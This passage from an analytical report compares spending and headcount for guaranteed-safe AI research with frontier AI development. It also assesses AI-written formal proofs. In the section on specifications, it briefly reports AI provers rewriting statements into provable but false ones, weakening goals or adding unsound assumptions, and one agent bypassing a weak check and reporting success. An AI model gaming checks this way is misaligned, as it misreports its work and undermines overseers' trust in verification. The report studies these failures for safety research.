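Using total costs instead of research spending has a smaller but still large effect. OpenAI's third-quarter costs, including stock pay, equal $94 billion a year, which is 2,120 times the core total, compared with 780 times for research spending. Much of the difference is the cost of running a business with customers. Capital spending would be far more misleading because most of it is unrelated to frontier research. For the five cloud and internet companies, it is $624 billion a year, about 14,000 times the core total.

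Doubts about ARIA's programme matter less when the total includes the other funders. Counting only ARIA's theory projects and pilots would cut its contribution by 85%, but the core total would fall only to $28.0 million, and OpenAI's ratio would rise from 780 to 1,230.

Frontier developers far outspend guaranteed-safe AI research under every reasonable way of counting. The smallest ratio in the table is 40 to 1. That figure comes from counting alignment theory and mathematical start-ups as guaranteed-safe AI, and comparing them with a single company's spending from before the summer, excluding its researchers' pay.

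### Safety research inside the companies

A ratio of several hundred to one compares all frontier research, including safety research, with work on proofs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divided its compute. Safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If the other 94% all went to making models more capable, Anthropic used about 16 times as much compute on capabilities as on safety.

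Larsen and Dean, who write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, use almost the same proportions as Anthropic's in an example of what a developer might disclose. Their imaginary company puts 64% of its compute into improving capabilities and 4% into other research, again a ratio of 16 to 1. This doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's figures, because Larsen and Dean offer theirs only as an illustration and published them two months later. There is no comparable figure for OpenAI, Google or Meta to show whether Anthropic is typical.

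People could also disagree about what counts as safety research. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. A company that called such work safety research would report a higher safety share without changing its work. One week is also a short sample, because a large training run could lower the safety share for as long as it lasted.

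Taken at face value, though, 6% of Anthropic's research compute at the third-quarter rate is worth about $1.6 billion a year, assuming that safety researchers' computing costs the same as everyone else's. That is 82 times ARIA's yearly average, 36 times all core funding and five times the full total with alignment theory and proof companies included. Anthropic's safety teams probably use computing worth more than the combined budgets of everyone working on machine-checked proofs and alignment theory.

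The gap between frontier research and guaranteed-safe AI therefore has two parts. Anthropic uses about 16 times as much compute for capabilities as for safety, and its safety compute is worth about 36 times the core funding for proofs about AI. The second gap reflects a choice of method more than a lack of concern for safety. Putting 1% of its safety compute into formal guarantees would cost Anthropic about $16 million a year, nearly as much as ARIA spends.

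Changes in how developers divide their compute could also matter more than any likely change in grants. Larsen and Dean propose that companies disclose how they use compute, have an auditor check the disclosure, and then move some compute away from capabilities. In their example of a slower pace, safety and other non-capabilities research rises from 4% of all compute to 11%. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, those seven percentage points would be worth about $2.8 billion a year. They roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 and capping capabilities research at 15% would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI research itself) by a year.

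*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its chips among capabilities, safety and customers. A regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities can be delayed. Taking extra chips for safety from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking them from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models. Which source involves the smaller loss depends on how much customers would gain once the capabilities research was finished.

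In Gan's main simulation, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Those reductions depend on an assumed relationship between compute and safety knowledge, which nobody has measured. The relationship may be especially weak for guaranteed-safe AI, because people have to judge the specifications and world models no matter how much compute they have.

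## How many people can do the work

Nobody has counted the people with the skills for guaranteed-safe AI research. The closest available data are membership lists and download counts for proof software, which count a student who finished one tutorial the same as an engineer who verified an operating system. The estimate here therefore separates people who can use a proof tool, people who can carry out a large proof project, and people who can do that and also understand machine learning. Each group is much smaller than the one before it, and the estimates for the smaller groups depend more on assumptions.

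### People who can use a proof tool

Lean has the best public usage figures of any proof assistant, a program that checks the formal proofs people write in it. Its chat forum had 12,000 members in August 2025, according to the Lean community discussion *Are there many Lean users now?* (2025). People had installed Lean's extension for a popular code editor almost 90,000 times from Microsoft's store and 40,000 times from an open-source alternative.

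Installs overstate the number of users. One participant, who had a few dozen virtual machines, mentioned that some people have several computers and others installed Lean for a workshop and never used it again. The participant conservatively estimated that 20% of installs represent active users, which would mean 26,000 people across the two stores. The forum count is probably too low, since many users never join.

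A reasonable estimate for Lean is therefore 12,000 to 26,000 users. People also use Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq), the older proof assistants used for the seL4 and CompCert proofs. If all the other tools together have as many users as Lean, about 25,000 to 50,000 people can use a proof assistant.

Lean's forum had 5,000 members in November 2021, according to Lean FRO's *About*, a history by the non-profit that develops Lean, so membership more than doubled in under four years. University teaching explains only a little of this. Lecturers had taught just over 50 courses with Lean by May 2025, which would have reached about 1,500 people, assuming 30 students per course. Most users must have learned it alone, at work or in a research group.

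### People who can carry a large proof project

Someone who can finish an exercise in Lean can't necessarily lead a proof about a real system. On a large project, somebody has to split the main theorem into hundreds of smaller ones, choose definitions that will still work a year later, and repair the proof whenever the software changes.

The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 588 contributors to mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which contains 220,675 theorems. These contributors make up between 2% and 5% of Lean's estimated users. Experienced members review every contribution, so each contributor has met some standard, but a single accepted lemma is enough to be counted. Someone who has formalised a theorem in algebra may also not know how to model a power grid. In *Number of contributors to mathlib?*, Levinson (2024) found a figure of about 300 in January 2024 and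 thought it seemed low, so the apparent doubling since then may partly reflect how the site counts contributors.

The table builds an estimate from the mathlib figure.

| Group | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | 200 | 200 | A third of mathlib's contributors, assumed to have done sustained work |
| Other proof assistants | 400 | 800 | Assumed to be two to four times Lean's number |
| Companies and government laboratories | 300 | 1,000 | Assumed |
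| Total | 900 | 2,000 | |

The figure for other proof assistants is higher than the figure for Lean because researchers used them for most large software proofs of the past twenty years. The third line is an allowance for firms such as Galois, an American company that does formal-methods work for government, and for Amazon's Automated Reasoning Group, which applies proofs to the company's cloud services. It is not a sum of reported headcounts, and it accounts for more than half of the difference between the two totals.

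*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) provides a rough check. It includes answers from 130 leading specialists, three of them Turing Award winners. Because it was a survey of prominent people's opinions about the field, not a headcount, 130 is only a minimum for the number of senior specialists six years ago. If each of them had ten colleagues or former students who could run a large proof, that would make 1,300 people. This falls inside the range but is too rough an estimate to narrow it.

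Even 2,000 specialists could not verify much software by hand. Shankar estimates in *Formal Methods at Scale* that one person can produce 1,500 to 3,000 lines of verified code a year, compared with 4,000 to 7,000 lines of critical code without proofs. At that rate, 1,500 specialists would verify 2.3 to 4.5 million lines a year, enough for 28 to 56 quadcopters with as much software as the one in HACMS. Some of them would also have to maintain existing proofs, which can be considerably harder than maintaining the code. Shankar's rates are for proofs that people wrote themselves, before AI took over much of the writing.

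### People who also know machine learning

Proving something about a neural controller requires knowledge of both machine learning and formal proof. Suppose the machine-learning specialists train a network to run a power grid, and the proof specialists can't find a certificate for it. The problem could be the network, the kind of certificate they chose, or a world model that allows impossible disturbances. A team can divide the work, but at least one member has to understand both fields well enough to know what to change.

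ARIA's theory teams suggest who is available. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey, who are developing a logic for verified machine learning, and Vanessa Kosoy, who studies AI safety through learning theory. But in a sample of 18 of the 22 projects, only three mention machine learning, learning theory or neural networks in their titles, while six mention categories or category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that describes how systems fit together. Titles are a crude test. Mirco Giacobbe's certificates, for instance, are useful for neural controllers, but his project's title doesn't say so. ARIA also chose these teams to design a mathematical language, which required theorists.

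If 10–20% of the people who can carry out a large proof also know machine learning well, between 90 and 400 people have both skills. The grants described earlier suggest a number near the lower end. ARIA funded 22 theory projects and nine pilots, and the first round of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems funded 11 projects, for a total of 42. If each had three people with both skills, there would be 126 such people, minus any who work on more than one project. Including people in companies and researchers without these grants, 200 is a fair central guess.

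### The machine-learning pool

Machine learning has much better statistics. NeurIPS 2025, one of the field's main yearly conferences, had about 26,382 registrants and accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions. Its 21,921 technical reviewers are the closest match for people who can carry out a large proof, because the organisers trust them to judge whether new research is sound. There are 11 to 24 times as many reviewers as people who can carry out such a proof, although a conference that needs so many reviewers can't be very selective in choosing them.

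NeurIPS attendance rose from 1,354 in 2010 to 15,390 in 2022, and by 2025 it was almost twenty times the 2010 figure and 71% above the 2022 figure. Lean's forum grew faster over roughly the same recent three years, from a much smaller base. The 2025 attendance figures are the latest because the 2026 conference opens on 6 December, according to NeurIPS.

Counts of the wider workforce are far larger. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts leading AI authors and inventors, whom a data company identified from visible work such as papers, datasets and models. It lists 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in Britain. The 21 countries in its chart total about 523,000. The data leave out China, a serious omission because Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* finds that China and the United States are extending their lead in top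 AI talent.

*Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the United States alone had 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. This is close to the 21-country total only by coincidence. CSET counts anyone who designs, trains, scales or deploys AI systems in a specialised technical job, whether or not they publish. It excludes people who merely use AI tools in other work, so its estimate is lower than earlier ones. American employers posted 331,445 advertisements for such jobs in 2025, or about 900 a day, which is roughly the low estimate of how many people worldwide can carry out a large proof project.

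### AI safety researchers and the part working on guarantees

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. Its count of 604 people at 67 organisations is rough, because the author made an intuitive guess for each organisation after checking its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. A reader also noticed that Apart Research was listed twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. Removing one row would lower the total to 594 or 564.

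Other errors probably make the estimate too low. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the author counted only teams that work full-time on safety, and accepted that many other employees may work on it some of the time. One commenter observed that each new edition had raised the estimates for past years, and inferred that the true current number was 50–100% higher, which would be 900 to 1,200 people. But part of the upward revision came from a simpler method that assigned each organisation its current size for every year since it was founded.

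Few of these people work on guarantees. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in an online guide to AI safety research, estimates that the approach has 10 to 100 full-time staff, which is between 2% and 17% of the 604. It lists Steve Omohundro, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark among the people involved, and Atlas Computing and LawZero among the organisations.

Estimating from funding gives a somewhat larger number. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the $44.3 million of core funding would pay for 177 people. But that sum includes all of ARIA's budget, some of which buys computing, and money for American teams that may not consider themselves part of AI safety. Both methods are consistent with about 100 people, though that figure could be wrong by a factor of two.

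The number of technical safety researchers grew by about 21% a year. A commenter on the same analysis guessed that research to make AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year, noting that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. If the number of capabilities researchers grew by 35% a year, the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers would rise by about 12% a year. The ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending is rising much faster, since Anthropic's compute spending has roughly quadrupled every year.

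### How long it takes to train more

People usually become proof engineers by doing a doctorate in formal methods or an apprenticeship with a group that already does large proofs. Shankar describes the people who verified seL4 as highly trained researchers and their students. A doctorate takes around five years, so a student who began in autumn 2026 would finish well after ARIA's programme ends in late 2027. Public programmes of three to five years mostly compete for existing specialists.

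Machine learning is easier to enter. Only 42% of the American authors and inventors in the AI Index hold a doctorate, and another 34% have a master's degree. Companies can hire from a large supply of software engineers and teach them the remaining skills on the job.

Doctorates still matter for research, and machine learning attracts far more students than formal methods. Inside Higher Ed reported that 28% of new computing doctorates were in AI or machine learning in one of the Computing Research Association's yearly surveys of North American departments. Formal methods was not among the five most popular specialities.

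Stanford HAI uses the same survey to show where new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada go. In 2024, 288 went into industry, 145 into academia and nine into government, a total of 442, up from 362 in 2022. Academia accounted for 66 of the 80 additional graduates, and industry's share fell from 77% to 65%. This is mildly good news for guaranteed-safe AI research, because a university group can recruit somebody with machine-learning training and teach them verification.

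The supply of doctoral students may soon fall. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports a 15% drop in newly admitted computer science doctoral students in 2025, which will mean fewer graduates around 2030. Lack of interest is not the cause, since the association also reports that applications to computing doctorates at the departments surveyed rose from 19,913 in 2022 to 35,490 in 2025. More than four-fifths of the 2025 applications came from abroad. Funding for student places, or visas for admitted students, could therefore enlarge the field, but only slowly.

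Mathematicians who already use Lean and programmers who already write critical software could probably contribute sooner. DARPA's PROVERS programme depends on this. AI safety also has research fellowships that last only months, but they mainly bring in junior people, and experienced supervisors are scarce.

### Pay and recruitment

Grant-funded groups find it hard to compete with frontier AI companies on pay. OpenAI's accounts show stock pay of $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to $2.5 million a year for each of about 4,100 employees. If headcount has grown by half since the spring, the average is $1.7 million. Anthropic's estimated stock pay is between $0.7 million and $1.5 million per employee. These averages exclude salaries, and a few senior researchers can receive many times as much as a typical employee.

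The average ARIA theory project receives £159,000 ($207,000), about what the average OpenAI employee receives in stock in a month. If a university researcher costs £100,000 a year with overheads, the grant pays for one person for 19 months.

ARIA's cybersecurity call is more generous. A two-person team with the smallest grant, £2.5 million, would have £550,000 per person left after spending the maximum on computing over seven cycles. A four-person team with the largest grant would have £525,000 each. Either amount is about $700,000 per person for just over a year, which would let a team offer competitive salaries even after covering overheads. The biggest recruiting problem may be that a specialist would have to leave a secure job for at most 15 months of work.

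Records of individual careers show verification researchers going to large technology companies, but seldom to frontier developers. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, worked at SRI and Microsoft Research and is now at Amazon. Lean FRO's *People* page lists 11 past members of Lean's development team with their employers. Five are at universities, two at Microsoft, and one each at Amazon, Apple and OctoML, a machine-learning start-up. The other, Daniel Selsam, is at OpenAI, the only frontier developer on the list. The page may be out of date, and 11 people are too few to establish a trend.

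Start-ups are now recruiting from the same group. Two of &Truth's founders, Clark Barrett and Ilya Sergey, came from university verification groups. Another start-up, Pramaana Labs, launched in June 2026 with $27 million for verification in Lean, according to Lean FRO. These companies may attract more students to the field by offering well-paid jobs outside universities. In the short run, though, they take senior people away from teaching and publicly funded projects.

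Applicant numbers can overstate the supply of proof specialists. More than 1,000 people had applied to Axiom by August 2025, which led one Lean user to ask whether there were now tens of thousands of others. Another replied that Axiom was also hiring machine-learning engineers, who are much more common.

A frontier developer could hire most of the rarest specialists. Paying OpenAI's average stock compensation to 200 people who know both proofs and machine learning would cost about $500 million a year. This is 1.5% of what OpenAI spends on research and development, but 11 times all the core funding for guaranteed-safe AI research. Few moves to frontier developers have been recorded, which suggests that these companies have not tried to hire these specialists, perhaps because they can get much of what they need from AI that writes proofs.

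### The ratio in people

The ratio depends on skill level, so each row of the table compares people at roughly the same level. The staff figures combine 3,000 to 6,000 people at Anthropic with 4,100 at OpenAI.

| Machine learning | Number | Proofs | Number | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors and inventors in 21 countries | 523,000 | Users of proof assistants | 25,000–50,000 | 10–21 |
| NeurIPS technical reviewers | 21,921 | People who can carry a large proof | 900–2,000 | 11–24 |
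| Staff of Anthropic and OpenAI | 7,100–10,100 | Full-time guaranteed-safe AI researchers | about 100 | 71–101 |

The whole field of formal methods is therefore between a tenth and a twenty-fifth the size of machine learning, if the widest count excludes China. The gap is larger in the bottom row because few proof specialists work on AI safety, and because the companies' staff include salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research. If half of the staff are researchers, that row's ratio falls to between 36 and 51.

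The combined research spending of Anthropic and OpenAI is 1,370 times the core funding for guaranteed-safe AI. If the companies have 8,600 employees, the middle of the range, they have 86 times as many people as guaranteed-safe AI research. They also spend about 16 times as much on research per person, about $7.0 million compared with about $443,000. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1,370.

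Most of the difference in spending per person comes from computing. Anthropic's research compute alone costs between $4.4 million and $8.7 million a year per employee at the third-quarter rate, several times its average stock pay. Training a frontier model takes far more computing than a theorist needs to design a specification language, and a company can double its order for chips without doubling its staff.

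If only 50 people work full-time on guarantees, the companies have 172 times as many people, double the earlier ratio, and spend 8 times as much per person, half the earlier ratio. Counting only the companies' researchers lowers the ratio in people and raises the ratio in spending per person. The ratio in people is still much smaller than the ratio in money unless the number of full-time guarantee researchers is close to the minimum of 10.

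A larger budget would therefore run into a shortage of people fairly soon. At the current $443,000 per person, ten times as much core funding would pay for 1,000 researchers. That is more than the low estimate of how many people can carry out a large proof project, and about five times the number who also know machine learning. Funders could attract some researchers from ordinary software verification, but DARPA, Amazon and the start-ups want them too. Much of the additional money would have to go to doctoral places, which take years to produce a specialist, or to computing, which funders can buy immediately.

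## Whether AI-written proofs make up for scarce money and people

Buying computing power helps a field that is short of people only if computers can do some of their work. According to the substitution claim, they now can. Frontier developers spend billions of dollars a year on models that can write proofs, others can pay to use them, and a small trusted proof checker confirms the results. A small field would need neither its own large models nor thousands of proof engineers. ARIA (2025) cancelled its machine-learning grant partly for this reason. Even if AI writes the proofs, somebody still has to decide what to prove and describe the world in which it should hold.

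### Why the author of a proof can be untrustworthy

A proof checker applies a short list of rules, such as one that allows it to conclude B from "A" and "if A, then B". An AI agent may try thousands of routes to a theorem, but the checker goes through only the finished proof, so its work depends on the proof's length, not on how hard the proof was to find. The checker rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule, so a careless or dishonest author can waste computing time but can't get a false theorem past a sound checker. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, calls this pairing of language models and ordinary checkers "a marriage made in heaven".

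*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a bug from work on SymCrypt, Microsoft's encryption library. A short function was meant to compare two lists of numbers and return 255 if they were equal and 0 if they differed. The code shifted a value by 8 bits instead of 16, so it returned a number other than 0 for some unequal lists, which could have exposed information about a secret key. The theorem required 0 for every unequal pair, so it was false for this code, and no person or AI could have proved it. Once the researchers corrected the shift, their tools proved the theorem automatically.

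Software can also check a proof without anyone reading it. Six checkers accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17.4 million lines of Lean that no human has read, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Using several checkers protects against a fault in any one of them.

People have to trust what the checker takes as given: the statement of the theorem, the definitions in it and the model of the computer. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind project on the code library behind the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which depend on about 26,000 trusted lines, or 0.4% as many. At 50 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 13 weeks to audit the trusted lines and more than 60 years to audit the rest.

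### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

The broadest demonstration started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs these tests on open-source software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries. Anthropic did this work with Theorem, one of the proof start-ups.

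The researchers turned existing tests into theorems. A fuzz test covers only the inputs that somebody tries, while each theorem covers every input under 64 megabytes. It states that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their own code). Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, and Rocq's checker confirmed them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits:

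- the theorems cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library, so the same library may have bugs elsewhere;
- each program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V chip, with a fixed amount of memory;
- Linux behaves as the researchers' model describes.

Claude patched some of the programs before proving anything about them, so those theorems apply to the patched versions. Anthropic also released specifications for targets it couldn't prove, so the 239 proved entry points come from a longer list of targets.

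*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof in a few weeks. Anthropic names 15 authors. If all of them worked full-time for four weeks, their labour came to a little over one person-year, not counting the cost of computing. The seL4 operating-system core took about 20 person-years.

The seL4 proof is much stronger, however, because it shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. A no-crash theorem allows wrong answers, so a picture decoder that turned every file into a blank image could pass. Part of the Claude project came closer to what seL4 proved. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, matches its published standard. Claude found hundreds of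 errors that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in the widely used library libexpat.

The choice of property probably explains much of the speed. "Does not crash" means the same thing for every library, and the rest of each specification came from the old tests, so nobody had to write 123 specifications from scratch.

### Benchmarks and whole systems

Models have improved quickly at small proofs, as scores on the DafnyBench benchmark show. Dafny is a programming language in which people write down what a function should do, and a solver tries to prove that it does. DafnyBench contains 782 Dafny programs with the solver's hints removed, and a model has to restore them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a best score of about 68% in the original study and 89% for the strongest single model in a later one, where all the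 models together solved 96%. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% for an agent using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

VeriContest, published in May 2026, was harder. It has 946 programming-contest problems in Rust. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92.18% of them but completed only 13.95% of the proofs when given correct code and a specification. Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reported a solution that used the verifier named in its title. A low score can therefore be due to the tools a model uses as much as to the model itself.

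Both benchmarks supply the specification and use short, self-contained programs. *SWE-Proof* (2026) is closer to ordinary work, with formal specifications and proofs for 500 real software issues. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) also tests proofs that span a whole code repository. Its system, CoCo-Prover, had the best success rate on all five of its benchmarks and reached 100% on two, while costing up to 30.9% less than the strongest alternative. It saves money by choosing which unfinished part of a proof to work on next. A small group can make this kind of improvement without training a model.

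Small groups may not need specialised proof software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports better results from giving whole lemmas to Claude Code, an ordinary programming tool, than from using purpose-built proof-search systems.

Results on real software are better evidence than benchmarks. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes using AI to verify an encryption library inside Signal without changing the code that runs, though the work covered only the portable version and not the faster processor-specific versions. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a development process in which many AI systems rely on formal methods, and concludes that machine verification is both affordable and essential to productivity at the speed AI works. In mathematics, Anthropic reports that Claude wrote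 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

AI also lets more people use proof tools, because it can replace knowledge of a particular tool. Donaldson had never used Lean before he completed a sizeable proof with Claude's help. But he had already spent twelve years on formal methods, so his experience doesn't show that AI can replace judgement about proofs.

### What a verified line costs

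The clearest price comes from the SymCrypt project, whose researchers estimate that AI agents cost "a few dollars" per line of Rust to verify. If that means $3 to $5, verifying all 16,680 lines would have cost about $50,000 to $83,000. The agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof.

The table compares this with human-written proofs, priced at the $250,000 per person-year assumed earlier for safety researchers. The rate for ordinary code is Shankar's estimate.

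| Work | Labour | Cost per line of code |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, including tools and methods | 20 person-years for 8,700 lines | $575 |
| seL4, proof only | 11 person-years for 8,700 lines | $316 |
| Ordinary verified code, by hand | 1 person-year for 1,500–3,000 lines | $83–167 |
| SymCrypt, AI charges only | None counted | $3–5 |
| SymCrypt with one person-year of staff time | Assumed | $18–20 |
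| SymCrypt with five person-years of staff time | Assumed | $78–80 |

AI charges alone are 17 to 56 times lower than the cost of ordinary verified code written by hand. But the SymCrypt researchers also had to write specifications, review theorems and guide the agents, and the total cost now depends mainly on this staff time. If that work took five person-years, the total was only slightly below the cost of the cheapest hand-written work. The project also depended on Aeneas, a tool for translating Rust into Lean that researchers had been developing since at least 2022.

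Prices also vary greatly between models. *Djinnlang* (2026) had two AI agents write and prove the same three small programs from the same specifications. Claude Code took 21 hours and cost $1,026, nearly two-thirds of which went to making the programs faster. OpenAI's Codex took 33 minutes and cost about $47. Newer models can be both cheaper and better. On seven hard SymCrypt proofs, Claude Opus 5 cost 2.5 times less than Opus 4.8 and was the only one of three models to finish them all.

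A team in ARIA's cybersecurity call may spend £200,000 on computing in one eight-week cycle. At SymCrypt's verification cost per line, that would pay for verifying 52,000 to 87,000 lines, or six to ten times as much code as seL4 contains. A shortage of money for computing is therefore unlikely to limit such a team.

Cheap proofs could also solve the old problem of re-verifying code after it changes. Donaldson notes that one change to seL4 took about a person-year to re-verify. At SymCrypt's rate, proving the entire kernel from scratch would cost $26,000 to $44,000 in AI charges, although operating-system code may be harder to verify than encryption code.

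### Specifications are now the bottleneck

An AI that can't prove a statement can sometimes change it into one it can prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers took the true statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 45, and gave one system a false version with 51 instead of 45. The system declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable.

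A specification for the grid controller could fail in the same way. If its assumptions about supply and demand contradicted each other, every controller would satisfy it, including one that cut power to the whole country. The checker would correctly accept the proof, because the error is in the specification.

Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent whose Lean statements were valid code 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. When frontier models wrote formal descriptions of existing software, nearly all the descriptions were valid code, but they scored only about 46% for agreement with the software's behavior. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells expertise in specifications, but these figures come from other researchers. The problem also occurs in mathematics, where language is much more exact. Novaknown reports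 that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI, or 13%, did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

Proving the wrong property of security software can be dangerous. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) lists defects that survived a complete proof, including a transposed step in a routine that derives encryption keys. In another case, an AI agent bypassed a weak check and reported success. The SymCrypt researchers saw models try to weaken the goal or add unsound assumptions, and concluded that people must review every theorem statement carefully.

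Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* found no such cheating. When people's mistakes had weakened a theorem, Claude proved the stronger version they had intended. But those mistakes were in the trusted definitions, where a proof checker can't find them, and the team found most of them only after building its own auditing tool. An honest model therefore reduces the need to look for cheating, but people still have to review the definitions.

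AI can help review specifications, but current models miss too many errors to do it alone. In one test that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. Judges could improve as quickly as provers have, but their progress is harder to measure because no checker can verify whether a specification captures what people want.

SymCrypt was a favourable case because the encryption methods already had public standards, which the researchers condensed from 25,729 lines of text into 2,827 lines of core specification. No such standard defines safe behaviour for an AI agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that AI translations of plain-language rules into formal ones were usually valid in form but often wrong in meaning, so a proof based on them could give false assurance.

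### World models need evidence from the world

AI can already build detailed models of software. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. Python has no precise written definition, so the agents had to work out its behaviour from the code. They tested every translated function against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent reviewed the result. By November 2026 the translations covered 16% of CPython in 613,318 lines of Lean and had led to 418 bug reports.

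This method depends on being able to run the original system as often as necessary. Engineers can't disconnect power stations from Britain's grid tens of thousands of times to test the equations. They can use physics, measurements and records of past faults, but they have few records of the rare combinations that cause blackouts. AI could write the equations and search the records, but that wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

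Social systems are even harder to model. ARIA's revised thesis names supply chains and clinical trials as possible uses alongside the grid. Suppliers and patients may change their behaviour once they know how an AI system makes decisions, so a model fitted to their earlier behaviour would be wrong.

Even a model of software has to leave something out. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) describes a test in which Claude helped to run a Lean-verified program 105 million times. The application code had no memory errors, but the test found two bugs in parts the proofs didn't cover, one of them in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need. Software researchers can often extend proofs to cover more of the system. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about the compiled program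 that the processor runs, so a faulty compiler can't invalidate the result.

Cheaper proofs do not change the probability of an error in the model of the grid, so the guarantee for a year of operation is the same whether the proof cost $5 million or $5.

### Proofs about large neural networks

Neural networks create a different difficulty, because a proof about one may be too long. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If a verifier can't determine in advance which of these two things *k* of the units will do, it may have to check up to 2ᵏ combinations, which is about a billion for 30 units and more than 10⁹⁰ for 300. Verifying these networks is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

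Verifiers avoid most of the combinations by calculating a range for each unit's output, but the ranges can become too wide to be useful. Suppose *x* is between 0 and 1 and a network computes *x* − *x*. The answer is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges allows anything from −1 to 1. Over many layers, these small losses of precision can grow until the verifier can't rule out a dangerous output that the network never produces. Donaldson describes the same trade-off in ordinary software, where ignoring detail makes verification faster but produces false alarms.

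The certificate for the grid controller has this problem because its third condition covers every state in the safe region. AI may find the function *V* much faster than a person could, but a verifier then has to reason about the network's behaviour over the whole region. If even the shortest proof has to treat a billion cases separately, the AI must write out every case and the checker must go through each one. A better prover helps only where the network has some regularity that allows a shorter proof, and ordinary training doesn't ensure such regularity.

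Clever methods and enough computing may be sufficient to prove small controllers safe. But a frontier language model has billions of parameters and accepts almost any text, and nobody has a formal definition of "harmful advice" to use in a proof. Success with 180 million lines about ordinary programs is little evidence that either problem will be solved.

Engineers can instead restrict what an unverified network can do by placing a small verified monitor between it and the outside world, like the geofence in HACMS. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that monitoring an agent as it runs was the only approach with demonstrated production use, though its guarantees covered one action or a short sequence of actions. In one study, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably result in the agent completing its task safely. If a monitor prevents harm by stopping the work, customers could switch to an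 unverified system.

Developers could also have AI write the controller as an ordinary program instead of training a network. The evidence from SymCrypt and Signal would then apply more directly, but the program might control the grid less efficiently.

### Access, price and trust in the models

A field that relies on frontier models depends on a few companies continuing to sell access to them. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) warns that the cost of access may favour well-funded organisations, although the same tools help small teams that can't afford verification experts. If costs are similar to those for SymCrypt, an ARIA-funded team should be able to afford them. Losing access to the newest model would be more serious, since Opus 5 completed all seven hard proofs and the older Opus 4.8 did not.

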